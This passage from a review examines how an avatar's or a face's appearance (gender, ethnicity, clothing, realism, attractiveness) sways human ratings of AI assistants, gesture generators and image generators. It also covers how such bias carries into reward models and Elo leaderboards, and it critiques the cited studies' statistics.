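Players were randomly assigned a face for the manager, but the researchers grouped them by how they perceived it. Each player rated how feminine and how masculine the manager looked, and the face counted as feminine for that player if the feminine rating was higher. The researchers did this because people disagreed a good deal about the faces, and some found the "male" face rather feminine. But these perceptions were not random, and players reported them after learning whether they had won, immediately before rating the manager. A player who liked the manager may have seen the face as more feminine, much as Nisbett and Wilson's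 students found a man's looks more appealing when they liked him. Grouping players by assigned face would have ruled this out, although the disagreement about the faces would have diluted any effect.

The faces also differed in more than gender. In the independent ratings, the female faces scored higher than the male faces on both competence (6.61 to 6.18 for the high-competence pair and 5.74 to 4.28 for the low-competence pair) and warmth (6.16 to 5.75 and 6.39 to 4.73). The warmth factor in this analysis included attractiveness, so the players may have been responding to a nicer face rather than to its gender.

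The two experiments differed in what they told players about competence, as well as in format. Players in the text experiment read a statement about the manager's problem-solving, while players in the face experiment saw only a face that other people had thought looked competent, and the low-competence faces were blurrier. It would be sensible to give such a face less weight than a written statement about ability. To test whether a face distracts people from what they know about competence, the researchers would have had to show some players both.

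The competence question also differed between the experiments. In the text experiment, players rated how competent the manager's evaluation was. In the face experiment, they answered "How competent do you think this manager appears?", which comes close to asking about looks. The trust question concerned the manager's evaluation in both experiments, so it is the better guide to whether a face affects how people rate a decision. But its result is less certain, with a p-value of 0.016 against 0.002 for competence. The researchers tested six ratings, and after a standard correction for six tests, the competence result would remain significant but the trust result would not. Fairness, which also concerned the evaluation, showed no significant gender effect.

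It is unclear whether the two formats differ, so these experiments are weak evidence that pictures trigger a bias that words don't. Han and colleagues analysed the experiments separately and report no test of whether gender mattered more with faces than with text. Among players who won, gender accounted for about 1% of the variation in competence ratings in the text experiment, which was not significant, and about 2% in the face experiment, which was.

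The claim that faces matter mainly to winners has the same weakness. The gender effect was significant among winners but not among losers, yet it did not differ significantly between the two groups. The effect on losers' competence ratings was also close to significant (p = 0.056).

The text result is more reliable than the face result because the researchers assigned the pronouns at random and analysed the ratings by assigned pronoun. A single "she" or "he" probably has little effect on how people rate an AI manager in this game. In the face experiment, people who saw their manager as feminine rated it slightly higher, but the reason is unclear.

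### Ethnicity in a simulated job interview

In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 215 people were interviewed for an imaginary customer support job. The interviewer was a photorealistic avatar that asked four questions aloud and replied in real time, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The four avatars were a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman, all in professional dress. Each participant's avatar then turned them down in a recorded message.

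Participants rated their trust in the interviewer before they heard the decision. Cognitive trust, or how reliable and capable the interviewer seemed, averaged 5.64 out of 7 for the Black avatars and 5.28 for the White ones. Participants interviewed by a Black avatar were also more willing to do another AI interview (4.07 against 3.70 out of 5) and more comfortable with being assessed by AI (3.83 against 3.37). The avatar's sex made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

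The experiment mainly tested whether it matters if the interviewer resembles the applicant. The participants were Black and White in similar numbers. About a quarter met an avatar that matched them in both race and gender, a quarter met one that matched in neither, and the rest had a match in only one. Matching had no significant effect on trust.

Matching did seem to matter after the rejection. Participants whose interviewer was of another race agreed more that their ethnicity had influenced their treatment, averaging 2.19 on a five-point scale against 1.82 for those whose interviewer shared their race, although both averages are on the "disagree" side. Ratings of the outcome's fairness averaged 2.92 when both race and gender matched and 2.90 when neither did, but 2.64 when only gender matched and 2.62 when only race did. Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed cues invite more scrutiny. That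 may be right, but the pattern is odd and has a p-value of 0.030 in an experiment with many tests, so it should be replicated before anyone uses it to design an avatar.

If these matching effects are real, the same face could lead some raters to favor an assistant more and others to favor it less. The size and even the sign of b, the appearance term in the Bradley-Terry formula, would then depend on which raters were hired.

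The higher trust in Black avatars was found with only four faces, two Black and two White. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that one of these faces may have looked friendlier or more attractive. As a rough calculation, suppose faces differ in how trustworthy they look, for reasons unrelated to race, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a point. The gap between the averages for the two Black and two White faces would then have the same standard deviation, however many people took part. Even if race had no effect, a gap of at least 0.36 points in either direction would turn up about 15% of the time.

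The quarter of a point is a made-up figure, but the problem is general. Recruiting more participants gives a better estimate of how people react to these four faces, but a better estimate of how they react to race requires more faces. Lau and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Biswas and colleagues, with recorded interviewers, that found no overall effect of the avatar's race or gender.

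### Clothing

Clothing had the largest effect of all the appearance cues in these experiments. In *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels*, Ashrafi, Graf and colleagues (2025) asked 47 people in Germany to fill in a health questionnaire with the help of six avatars, each of which read out five questions. The avatars were a male and a female doctor in medical clothes, a man and a woman in casual clothes, a woman in goth style, and a beaver. Participants rated each avatar after answering its five questions.

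The doctors scored 3.94 and 3.87 out of 5 for competence and the casually dressed man scored 3.13, although all six avatars had done the same job in the same way. Across the four conventional human avatars, the partial eta squared for clothing was 0.358, and the avatar's gender had no significant effect by itself. Medical dress raised the man's competence rating more than the woman's. The woman also had a lower warmth rating in medical dress.

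The figure of 0.358 in the health experiment is not comparable to the 0.009 for gender in the manager experiment. Each participant in the health experiment rated every avatar, so the analysis could remove the differences between generous and harsh raters, which makes any remaining effect look larger. Participants also saw a doctor and a man in a casual shirt within a few minutes, so they could hardly miss the contrast. Ashrafi and colleagues gave both doctors the title "Dr.", so the experiment shows the effect of presenting an avatar as a doctor, and how much of it is due to the clothes is unknown.

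Finally, participants chose the avatar they would prefer for such a questionnaire. Of the 44 choices reported, 28 were for a doctor, 14 for a casually dressed person, two for the beaver and none for the goth, although the casually dressed man and woman had the highest attractiveness ratings. Fitting the role seems to have mattered more than attractiveness, at least for a health questionnaire.

### Realistic, cartoon-like and self-made avatars

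Evidence on realism is mixed. In Germany, 491 people each watched one of four short videos in which an AI-generated presenter explained research on gene therapy for colour blindness. All four used the same script, which makes this a cleaner test than a live interview. Viewers rated the more realistic presenters higher than the cartoon-like ones for expertise, integrity and benevolence. They also rated the male presenters higher than the female ones for expertise, but not for integrity or benevolence. The realistic presenters averaged only 2.90 out of 5 for realism, against 2.07 for the cartoon-like ones. As with the job interviewers, there was only one example of each kind.

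Canales, Roble and Neff found no trust advantage for realistic avatars in *The Impact of Avatar Stylization on Trust*. They asked 66 people in virtual reality to imagine having a kidney lump that might be cancer. Each interviewed three doctors, one realistic, one caricatured and one in between, and rated each for trust. The doctor's style had no significant effect on these ratings. If anything, the realistic doctors seemed slightly less benevolent.

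Differences in quality may explain some of this. Professional artists made the virtual-reality caricatures, which moved with an actor's recorded motion, and seven participants did not notice that the styles differed. The cartoon-like science presenters came from an off-the-shelf video generator, so viewers may have marked them down for looking poorly made. The setting may also matter. Canales and colleagues cite work by Ring and colleagues in which people found cartoon proportions friendlier but realistic ones more suitable for medical uses.

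People may also respond to having made the avatar themselves. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 Americans chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some had no avatar, some picked one of seven ready-made cartoon animals, and some typed a description that an image generator used to draw a new avatar. Those who generated their own avatar reported more rapport with the chatbot than those who picked one (3.96 vs. 3.53 out of 5).

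However, neither group differed significantly from the people who had no avatar, so the results don't show whether making an avatar raised rapport or picking one from a gallery lowered it. People who picked a ready-made animal talked more about the AI system itself, and such conversations were associated with low rapport, which is weak evidence that picking from the gallery lowered it. The avatar had a significant effect only on rapport, out of seven outcomes that did not include trust or satisfaction.

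We can learn little about appearance from this experiment because Brandt and Wang did not control what the generated avatars looked like. But it matters for anyone who collects ratings from users of companion apps. If people rate a chatbot more generously when they designed its face, an app that lets them design it could get better ratings without giving better replies.

### Why the results disagree

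The table puts the differences on one scale, using rough conversions from the published averages and test statistics. The ratings were responses to different questions.

| Experiment | Higher-rated group | Lower-rated group | Rating | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI manager | Feminine-looking face | Masculine-looking face | Competence, trust | About 0.2 |
| AI manager (face experiment) | Players who won | Players who did not | Trust | About 0.6 |
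| Job interviewer | Black avatars | White avatars | Cognitive trust | About 0.3 |
| Health questionnaire | Doctors | Man in casual clothes | Competence | About 0.8 |
| Science video | Realistic presenters | Cartoon-like presenters | Expertise, integrity, benevolence | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Science video | Male presenters | Female presenters | Expertise | About 0.3 |
| Companion chatbot | Self-made avatar | Ready-made avatar | Rapport | About 0.5 |
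| Virtual doctors | None | None | Trust, by style | Not significant |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations means that a random rating of the favoured kind of face is higher than a random rating of the other kind about 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a difference of 0.8.

The results conflict most clearly on gender. Feminine-looking managers seemed more competent, and male science presenters seemed more expert. Gender made no significant difference among the job interviewers, and gender alone made none in the health questionnaire. Stereotypes about jobs could explain the result for science presenters, since people often associate science with men, but not the result for managers, since people associate management with men too.

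People may instead have been reacting to particular faces. Most of these experiments used one or two faces for each category, and two faces of the same gender can differ a great deal in warmth, attractiveness or apparent age. In the experiment with virtual doctors, the three styles made no significant difference to trust, but which of the three doctors a participant was rating made a large difference. An experimenter who had used two of those doctors to represent two ethnic groups could have reported a large effect of ethnicity.

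Chance may also have contributed, since several of the significant results have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and come from experiments that tested many ratings. Some disagreement is to be expected when one team asks about competence, another about rapport, and a third about willingness to be interviewed again.

Developers therefore can't use these experiments to estimate b for gender or ethnicity, or even to determine its sign. The result for the doctors is more believable because the effect was large and has an obvious explanation. An assistant dressed for its role will probably seem more competent, whatever the quality of its answers.

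### From impressions to choices

Canales and colleagues cite an experiment by Patel and MacDorman in which avatars gave people advice. People found the animated avatar eerier than a person on video, but only the wording of the advice changed their opinions. If raters behave the same way, a face could change how they see an assistant, including how trustworthy they find it, without changing which of two answers they prefer.

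People's choices can also differ by appearance when their trust ratings do not. At the end of the virtual-reality experiment, participants chose one of the three doctors for a second opinion. Their trust ratings had shown no preference for any style, yet 48% chose the doctor drawn in the in-between style and 26% chose each of the others. The evidence for this preference is weak (66 participants, p = 0.044), but it is still a reason not to treat trust ratings as a substitute for choices.

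None of these experiments changed only the face and asked people which answer was better, although one that did may exist in the large literature on virtual agents. The virtual-doctor experiment came closest. Each doctor gave the same recorded answers in all three styles, and different participants saw different combinations of doctor and style, so the choices can show the effect of style alone. But participants chose which of three doctors to consult, not which answer was more accurate, and the scenario presented the avatars as human doctors speaking through a new telehealth system.

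One of the male doctors was the favourite of only 15% of participants and the last choice of 62%. When the researchers asked participants why they had chosen their favourite, 44 of the 66 mentioned qualifications, competence or the quality of the answers, and only three mentioned features of the avatar. Yet Canales and colleagues had tested the scripts beforehand and picked ones that people rated about equally.

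They then ran follow-up tests online to find out what had put people off. Ratings of the three doctors did not differ significantly when people heard only the sound, or overall when people saw only still pictures. In the still pictures, the realistic version of the unpopular doctor had the highest rating for visual appeal. But when people watched silent videos, they again trusted him least. The likely cause was how he moved, either because of the actor's body language or because the avatar reproduced it badly.

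## Does an avatar's look change ratings of how it moves?

The experiment with virtual doctors could not fully separate movement from looks, because each doctor had a different actor, face and voice. Gesture research can separate them by using motion capture, which records how an actor's joints turn so that software can apply the same turns to any computer-drawn body. If raters score the same gesture differently on two avatars, the difference must come from how the avatars look. Few other tests of appearance bias keep the rated quality this constant, so the evidence on gesturing avatars is stronger than the evidence on assistants with faces.

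Du and colleagues ran three experiments with paid online participants. They took three 20-second recordings of different actors talking and made synthetic versions with three AI systems that generate gestures from speech. They showed the recorded and synthetic motion on avatars with different faces and bodies.

### Still, moving, blurred and masked faces

In the first experiment, 131 people each watched one of four versions of an avatar. Only the face differed between versions. One face was motionless, and one blinked and moved its lips with the speech. The other two were also motionless but were hidden, one by a blur and the other by an opaque mask.

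In the experiment mentioned earlier, a moving face made the gestures seem to match the speech better than a still one did. Participants seem to have rated the gestures higher because the lips moved in time with the words. Du and colleagues report no significant evidence that this effect depended on whether the motion was recorded or synthetic, so it looks like a plain shift in b. The shift was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.062 for the face against 0.725 for recorded versus synthetic motion. It could still mislead a developer who compares a system that animates the face with one that doesn't, and many papers on gesture generation show face and body together.

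Freezing an avatar's face can also affect ratings. Participants found the avatar less human with a still face than with a blurred or masked one, perhaps because a still face looks odd on a moving body. They found the mask more distracting than the blur, so Du and colleagues blurred the face in their next experiment.

The evidence for blurring faces rather than masking them is limited. It rests on what participants said distracted them, and people are poor judges of what influences their ratings. Ratings of how well the gestures matched the speech did not differ significantly between the mask and the blur, and the mask did not measurably narrow the gap between recorded and synthetic motion. With about 33 people per face, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

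### The same gestures on seven bodies

For the second experiment, Du and colleagues put the same motion on seven bodies and recruited 180 people, about 26 for each body. The most realistic body was a photorealistic avatar reconstructed from images of a real man, and the least realistic was a stick figure. The five in between were a detailed commercial character, a simpler one of the sort found in apps, a mannequin, and two versions of a standard computer model of the human body (a mesh), one with surface texture and one without. Participants saw recorded motion, synthetic motion, and mismatched clips, in which an actor's recorded gestures came from a different part of the talk than the words.

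The table gives the gap between the better and the worse clips in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| What participants rated | Clips compared | Photorealistic body | Stick figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the motion looked | Recorded and synthetic | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| How well gestures matched speech | Recorded and synthetic | 2.45 | 1.17 |
| How well gestures matched speech | Recorded and mismatched | 2.33 | 1.31 |
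| How much the gestures helped understanding | Recorded and synthetic | 1.81 | 0.75 |

If the ratings are normally distributed and d is measured in standard deviations, a random human-likeness rating of the recorded motion would be higher than a random rating of the synthetic motion about 97% of the time on the photorealistic body and about 73% of the time on the stick figure. The gestures were the same on both bodies, but s, which measures how well raters could tell good motion from bad, was roughly three times as large on the photorealistic one.

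Average scores barely showed this. The avatar's body had only a small overall effect on ratings of how human the motion looked, and no significant overall effect on ratings of how well it matched the speech. A researcher who checked for appearance bias by comparing the avatars' average scores would have found little evidence of it.

Raters did not become steadily more discerning as the avatars became more detailed. For the match between gestures and speech, the five bodies in the middle all had gaps between 1.40 and 1.83, although they ranged from a plain mannequin to a detailed commercial character. The photorealistic body had a noticeably larger gap, and the stick figure a noticeably smaller one. Since there was only one photorealistic avatar, it's hard to say how much of its advantage comes from photorealism and how much from that particular avatar.

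Du and colleagues told participants to ignore the speech when judging how human the motion looked, but participants still scored real human motion lower when it came with the wrong words. Part of the gap in human-likeness ratings may therefore have come from judgments of how well the motion fit the speech.

The third experiment, the silent side-by-side comparison, avoided this problem. Each of its 164 participants saw one of three bodies and judged which clip looked more natural and by how much. The preference for recorded motion was stronger on the photorealistic body and the textured mesh than on the stick figure, by 1.09 and 0.77 standard deviations respectively. The photorealistic body and the mesh did not differ significantly. So the stick figure weakened the preference even without sound, but the advantage of photorealism over an ordinary textured body is less certain.

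An older experiment had a similar result. In *Anthropomorphism influences perception of computer-animated characters' actions* (2007), Chaminade, Hodgins and Kawato animated several characters with either recorded motion or poses designed by an animator, and asked people whether each movement was biological or artificial. They used signal detection theory to separate people's ability to tell the two kinds of motion apart (s in the formula) from their general leaning towards one answer (b). People leaned less towards "biological" as the characters became more human-like, but their ability to tell the motions apart was worse only with the simplest character.

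Ng, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *From Audio to Photoreal Embodiment*, found that photorealistic avatars have an advantage over meshes when people judge subtle details of gesture. According to a later review, the meshes had no texture, so this doesn't contradict the silent experiment, but it suggests that an untextured mesh can hide small faults.

### The cost of hiding appearance

Showing gestures on a stick figure removes the face, the clothes and most signs of age or ethnicity, which should reduce the influence of looks on raters, but it also removes information about the motion. Suppose that system A beats system B in 76% of votes on a body that shows the motion clearly. If s falls to a third of its value on the stick figure, A wins only 59% of votes, and a researcher needs about eight times as many votes to show that A is better. A tie between two systems on a stick figure is therefore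 weak evidence that they are equally good.

If an avatar's appearance makes faults in its motion easier for raters to notice, it will also make them easier for users to notice. When the motion was synthetic, people who saw the photorealistic avatar felt that its gestures were less helpful for understanding than did people who saw the mannequin, the untextured mesh or the simple app character. Du and colleagues asked only one question about this impression and did not test what people had understood. The photorealistic avatar also seemed eerier with synthetic motion than with recorded motion, but there was no significant difference for the app character or the stick figure. Du and colleagues therefore advise against deploying the photorealistic avatar when its motion is unreliable, though they recommend it for testing.

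A larger s may therefore not mean only that raters notice faults more easily. They may see the same jerk of the arm on both bodies but mind it more on the one that otherwise looks like a person. The distinction hardly matters for ranking motion generators, since raters would prefer the better motion in either case. It matters more when choosing an avatar for a product, because a fault that loses votes on one body might lose none on another.

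### Realism also changes first impressions

Even if realism has little effect on average ratings of movement, it affects ratings of other things. In *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 13 studies with 2,343 participants in a network meta-analysis. This method compares several options at once, including pairs that few studies tested directly, by linking them through options the studies share. The researchers sorted the avatars into high, medium and low realism.

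Highly realistic avatars were rated more attractive than those of medium (p = 0.008) or low realism (p = 0.012). They were also trusted more than low-realism avatars, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). Trust in medium-realism avatars did not differ significantly from trust in either of the other groups. One of the 13 studies, the virtual-doctor experiment by Canales and colleagues, found no trust advantage for realism on its own.

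Tao and colleagues also conclude that medium realism is the eeriest, which fits the "uncanny valley", the idea that almost-human figures disturb people more than plainly artificial ones. Their evidence for this is weak because only five studies measured eeriness, none of the differences was significant, and they based the conclusion on a ranking of the three levels.

The meta-analysis did not cover ratings of movement, but it is relevant to broader questions such as "which assistant do you prefer?", where an avatar's attractiveness or apparent trustworthiness could sway the answer. Together, the meta-analysis and the gesture experiments suggest that realism mainly affects b when people rate the avatar, and s when they rate its motion. In both cases, it is unfair to compare two systems on different bodies.

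### One avatar for every system

The GENEA (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) Challenges were set up partly to avoid such comparisons. Research teams train gesture generators on the same recordings, and the organisers show all the results on the same avatar in the same scene. Any b that belongs to the avatar then cancels out when raters compare systems.

*Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2022 GENEA challenge, which used a gender-neutral avatar resembling a social robot. The avatar had no eyes or mouth because the teams were not generating gaze, lip movements or expressions, and the organisers wanted raters to watch the rest of the body. Some raters missed having a proper human face to look at. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023) kept the same avatar.

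Even when all the systems being compared use the same avatar, the choice of avatar still matters. If its body hides faults in movement, the systems will look more alike than they are. Their ranking also may not hold on a different body.

Outside the challenges, researchers mostly choose their own characters. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 papers from leading graphics and computer-vision conferences and found that their avatars varied widely in realism, artistic style and apparent personality. Only 19 of the 325 possible pairs of systems had been compared directly. For most of the others, nobody can tell whether a system scored higher because its motion was better or because its avatar made the motion look better.

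### When good motion passes for fitting motion

The first challenge used a shared avatar but had a different problem. *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with 125 raters each. In one, raters watched silent clips and scored how human the motion looked. In the other, raters heard the speech and scored how appropriate the gestures were for it, with instructions to disregard motion quality.

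As a low benchmark, the organisers included real human motion from a different stretch of speech. Because this motion was unrelated to the words, any system that responded to the speech should have had a chance of beating it, but none did. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median appropriateness score was 81 for human motion with the right speech, 56 for human motion with the wrong speech, and 50 for the best synthetic system.

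One explanation is that raters thought motion fitted the speech better when it looked lifelike. A later analysis of the same data, which Nagy and colleagues describe, found a correlation of over 0.5 between how realistic motion looked and how well raters thought it fitted. How energetic the motion looks may also affect ratings. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Saund and Marsella in which people read a transcript and watched silent gestures. They rated the real gestures no more fitting than random ones, and their ratings closely followed how energetic the speaker looked. Some of the mismatched motion may also have fitted by accident, since a gesture's rhythm can suit many sentences.

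This is closely related to appearance bias but isn't strictly an example of it, because the avatar looked the same in every clip. Raters judged a quality that was hard to assess by one they could see at a glance, even when told not to. Participants in the second experiment by Du and colleagues made the reverse mistake when they rated human motion lower because it came with the wrong words.

### Comparing a system with itself

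In 2022 the organisers removed most of the differences in motion quality instead of asking raters to ignore them, as they had before. Raters saw two clips with the same speech and motion from the same system, but in one of them the system had generated the motion for different speech. If the avatar says "it was this big", its hands might spread at the right moment in the matched clip and make gestures meant for another sentence in the other. Raters chose the clip whose motion fitted the speech better or called it a tie. A system whose motion doesn't depend on the speech should score about 50%, however good the motion looks.

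Raters preferred the matched clips of human motion 74% of the time in the full-body part of the challenge and 75% in the upper-body part. For the synthetic systems, the figure was between 51% and 61%. The most lifelike upper-body system had a median human-likeness score of 69, above the 63 for recorded human motion, but raters preferred its matched clips only 60% of the time. Under the 2020 design, such a system might well have appeared to gesture appropriately.

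Looks could still affect the ratings under the new design. The two clips in a pair showed different motion, and one might simply be nicer to watch. Each piece of motion appeared both as a match and as a mismatch for the speech, so this could not consistently favour matched or mismatched clips. But votes for the nicer motion don't reflect how well it fits the speech, and they pull every system's score towards 50%.

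Nagy and colleagues closed this gap by changing the speech instead. In their benchmark, both clips show the same motion on the same avatar and only the words differ, so nothing visible can favour one clip over the other. They also keep the speaker's voice the same and use each stretch of speech equally often as a match and as a mismatch.

Over 600 raters cast 16,000 votes on six published systems. Two systems, ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture, did best on realism in silent comparisons but scored about 50% on fit with the speech. A third, DiffuseStyleGesture, came last on realism but tied for the best fit score among the synthetic systems, at about 60%. Earlier studies had reported that most of these systems fit the speech nearly as well as human gestures, or better. None of the 26 papers in the review had used mismatched clips or any other control for the quality of the motion.

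This test measures how specific a gesture is to its words, which is narrower than whether a viewer would find it fitting. Gentle movements that suit almost any sentence would get a low score, near 50%, even when they suit the one they accompany.

Direct scoring is still used. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) separates silent clips from clips with sound, as the challenges do, but has raters score the timing and content of the gestures on seven-point scales. Lifelike motion could still raise those scores.

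Since the first benchmark results, a newer model called Seamless has roughly matched recorded human motion, according to the supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2026). It scored 75% on fit with the speech, against 74% for the human recordings, and nearly the same as them on realism. As systems get this close, the choice of body matters more, because a body that hides small differences in motion can make a slightly better system appear only equal.

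The benchmark's avatar was a textured mesh with a white mask over its face, and the camera cut off its feet so that sliding feet would not dominate the votes. In the silent experiment by Du and colleagues, the faults of synthetic motion were about as visible on a textured mesh as on a photorealistic body, so the avatar is probably not the only reason for the tie on realism. But their synthetic clips came from older systems with larger faults. Showing Seamless and the human recordings on a photorealistic body would be a stricter test.

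## Do raters favour attractive faces, and do trained models inherit this?

Gesture researchers can transfer the same motion from one body to another, but a portrait can't be separated from the face in it, so anyone judging its quality also has to look at the face. Most of the evidence on portraits comes from one paper, in which Mannering and colleagues tested human raters, a simulated leaderboard, five reward models and several image generators. Attractive faces had an advantage at every stage.

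### What the instructions ask for

Most open reward models for images are trained on a handful of datasets, whose instructions leave raters different amounts of room for taste. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe a web app in *Pick-a-Pic* where users typed a prompt, saw two images, and clicked the one they preferred or called a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. Kirstain and colleagues warn that the data may contain the users' biases.

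PickScore is a version of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, trained further on users' choices between images. It predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts. It often chose better-looking pictures than CLIP did, sometimes choosing ones that matched the prompt less well.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 people to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" for the second version of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD), described in *Human Preference Score v2*. Their guidelines tell raters to put an image first if it is more appealing and has higher fidelity, even when another matches the prompt better. How well the images match the prompt decides the ranking mainly when they are about equally appealing.

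For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) added real photographs to their dataset and had 9 to 19 people compare each pair of images on aesthetics, match to the prompt and coherence. Of these pairs, they trained their reward model only on those with more than 95% confidence in the raters' agreement. People largely agree about which faces are attractive, so this filter may keep pairs in which one face is clearly more attractive and drop pairs on which raters disagree.

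ImageRewardDB has the strictest instructions. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had raters score each image on seven-point scales, including one for match to the prompt and one for fidelity, and tick boxes for faults such as abnormal limbs before ranking the images. But even these instructions describe the top fidelity score as "No image errors, beautiful and coordinated pictures", and they don't help raters separate the beauty of a picture from the beauty of a face in it.

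| Dataset | Raters | Criterion | Choices | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | App users | Personal preference | 583,747 in the training set | PickScore |
| HPDv2 | 50 paid labellers | Aesthetic appeal, covering image quality and match to the prompt | 798,090 | HPSv2, later HPSv2.1 |
| HPDv3 | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | Aesthetics, match to the prompt and coherence (annotators) | 1.17 million | HPSv3 |
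| ImageRewardDB | Trained annotators | Match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | 136,892 | ImageReward |

### Ranking real faces as if AI had made them

To test whether the wording of the instructions matters, Mannering and colleagues analysed answers from 47 participants recruited through the survey site Prolific. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told them that AI had generated every face, but two in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the other two came from a generator trained on that collection. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the rest by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

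For the main analysis, the researchers excluded the generated faces and compared the two photographs in each set. If a participant ranked photograph X above photograph Y, and later rated X's face 60 for attractiveness and Y's 45, that set contributes a difference of +15. Averaging the 20 differences gives one number per participant, which should be around zero if attractiveness is unrelated to the ranking.

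Attractiveness bias was above zero under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). The differences were larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). Participants also tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no significant difference. Participants who took longer over the survey showed somewhat less attractiveness bias, but this could easily be chance.

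The result for the fidelity instruction matters most, because attractiveness is not part of fidelity. These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how strong the preference was. There are also two other possible explanations.

One limitation is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces. Ranking a face highly may have made it seem more attractive, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students found a likeable teacher better looking. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this. The order could also explain part of the difference in results between the instructions, since someone who has just ranked faces by aesthetic preference is likely to repeat that judgment when asked about attractiveness. About nine people saw each face, so the researchers could reduce the problem by replacing each person's own attractiveness ratings with those of the other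 participants.

The other explanation is the quality of the photography, since good light and a sharp lens improve a picture and also flatter the person in it. Mannering and colleagues assumed that the real photographs had comparable fidelity, and confirmed that CelebA-HQ's labels marked none of them as blurry. They also ran a detector of AI-generated images, which gave the generated faces a higher average probability of being fake in 87 of the 100 sets. This supports their assumption that the photographs were more realistic than the generated faces, but two photographs in the same set could still differ in quality.

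The wording effect is less certain than the main result. It comes from comparing two groups within a sample of 47, using a one-sided test for a larger bias under the aesthetic instruction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056. The fidelity instruction was even shorter than the brief definition in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, so a list of specific faults might have reduced the bias further.

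### Elo ratings and the simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards turn thousands of such choices into a ranking of image generators. Many use Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings gives the share of contests that A should win against B:

expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After each contest, the winner gains K × (1 − its expected share) points and the loser drops by the same number. K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K = 64 and equal ratings, the winner gains 32 points. If A is 124 points ahead, its expected share is 67%, so it gains about 21 points if it wins and drops about 43 if it loses.

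This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with one point on the earlier scale equal to about 174 Elo points. The main difference is that Elo ratings change after every vote, so they depend on the order of the votes, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch from Elo to Bradley-Terry because Bradley-Terry ratings were much more stable.

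Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard from the choices in their user study. They entered two imaginary competitors, one represented by the less attractive photograph in each set and the other by the more attractive generated face. They replayed the participants' choices 10,000 times in random order and averaged the final ratings, which largely removes the effect of order. They then repeated this with the more attractive photographs and the less attractive generated faces.

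| Pairing | Attractiveness, real | Attractiveness, generated | Elo lead, fidelity instruction | Elo lead, aesthetic instruction | Elo lead, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real, more attractive generated | 34.1 | 67.9 | Generated by 117 | Generated by 131 | Generated by 124 |
| More attractive real, less attractive generated | 63.5 | 53.7 | Generated by 3 | Real by 24 | Real by 12 |

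The researchers conclude that the winner depended largely on relative attractiveness rather than on whether an image was real. The attractive photographs' narrow win in the second pairing is consistent with this, because their advantage in attractiveness was only 9.8 points, compared with 33.8 for the generated faces in the first pairing. The generated faces were more attractive overall, which limited how large an advantage the photographs could have.

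A rough calculation can allow for this by assuming that the Elo lead of the real images is a fixed amount for being real plus a constant amount for each point of attractiveness. The two pairings then imply about 3.1 Elo points per point of attractiveness, and a lead of about 19 Elo points for generated images when attractiveness is equal. Attractiveness would account for roughly 105 of the 124 points in the first pairing. This supports the researchers' conclusion, but any two results fit a straight line, so the calculation can't show that the relationship is linear. The researchers also repeated the simulation at a range of attractiveness gaps and found an upward trend with a lot of scatter.

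The paper's standard error of 0.6 points for each rating is misleadingly small, because it measures only the variation between random orderings of the same votes. Each simulation used at most 940 choices, one from each of 47 people for each of 20 sets. Even if all those choices were independent, the standard error of the 124-point lead would be about 12 points. The reverse lead of 12 points is therefore indistinguishable from a tie.

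The question order is a problem here too, probably a larger one than in the main analysis. The researchers selected faces for each side using attractiveness ratings that participants gave after ranking the faces. If the ranking influenced the ratings, this selection created some of the 124-point lead.

Mannering and colleagues say the simulation demonstrates a vulnerability and does not measure distortion on any real leaderboard. A real generator would gain much less. If its faces were 10 points more attractive than a rival's, it would gain 31 Elo points on prompts that call for a face. About 38% of the prompts in ImageRewardDB are mainly about people, and with that mix the overall advantage would be about 12 Elo points.

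Twelve points can still matter between close competitors. In a text-model example from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of the code behind its leaderboards, the leading model's 95% confidence interval is about ±6.5 points.

### Forty edits to a hundred faces

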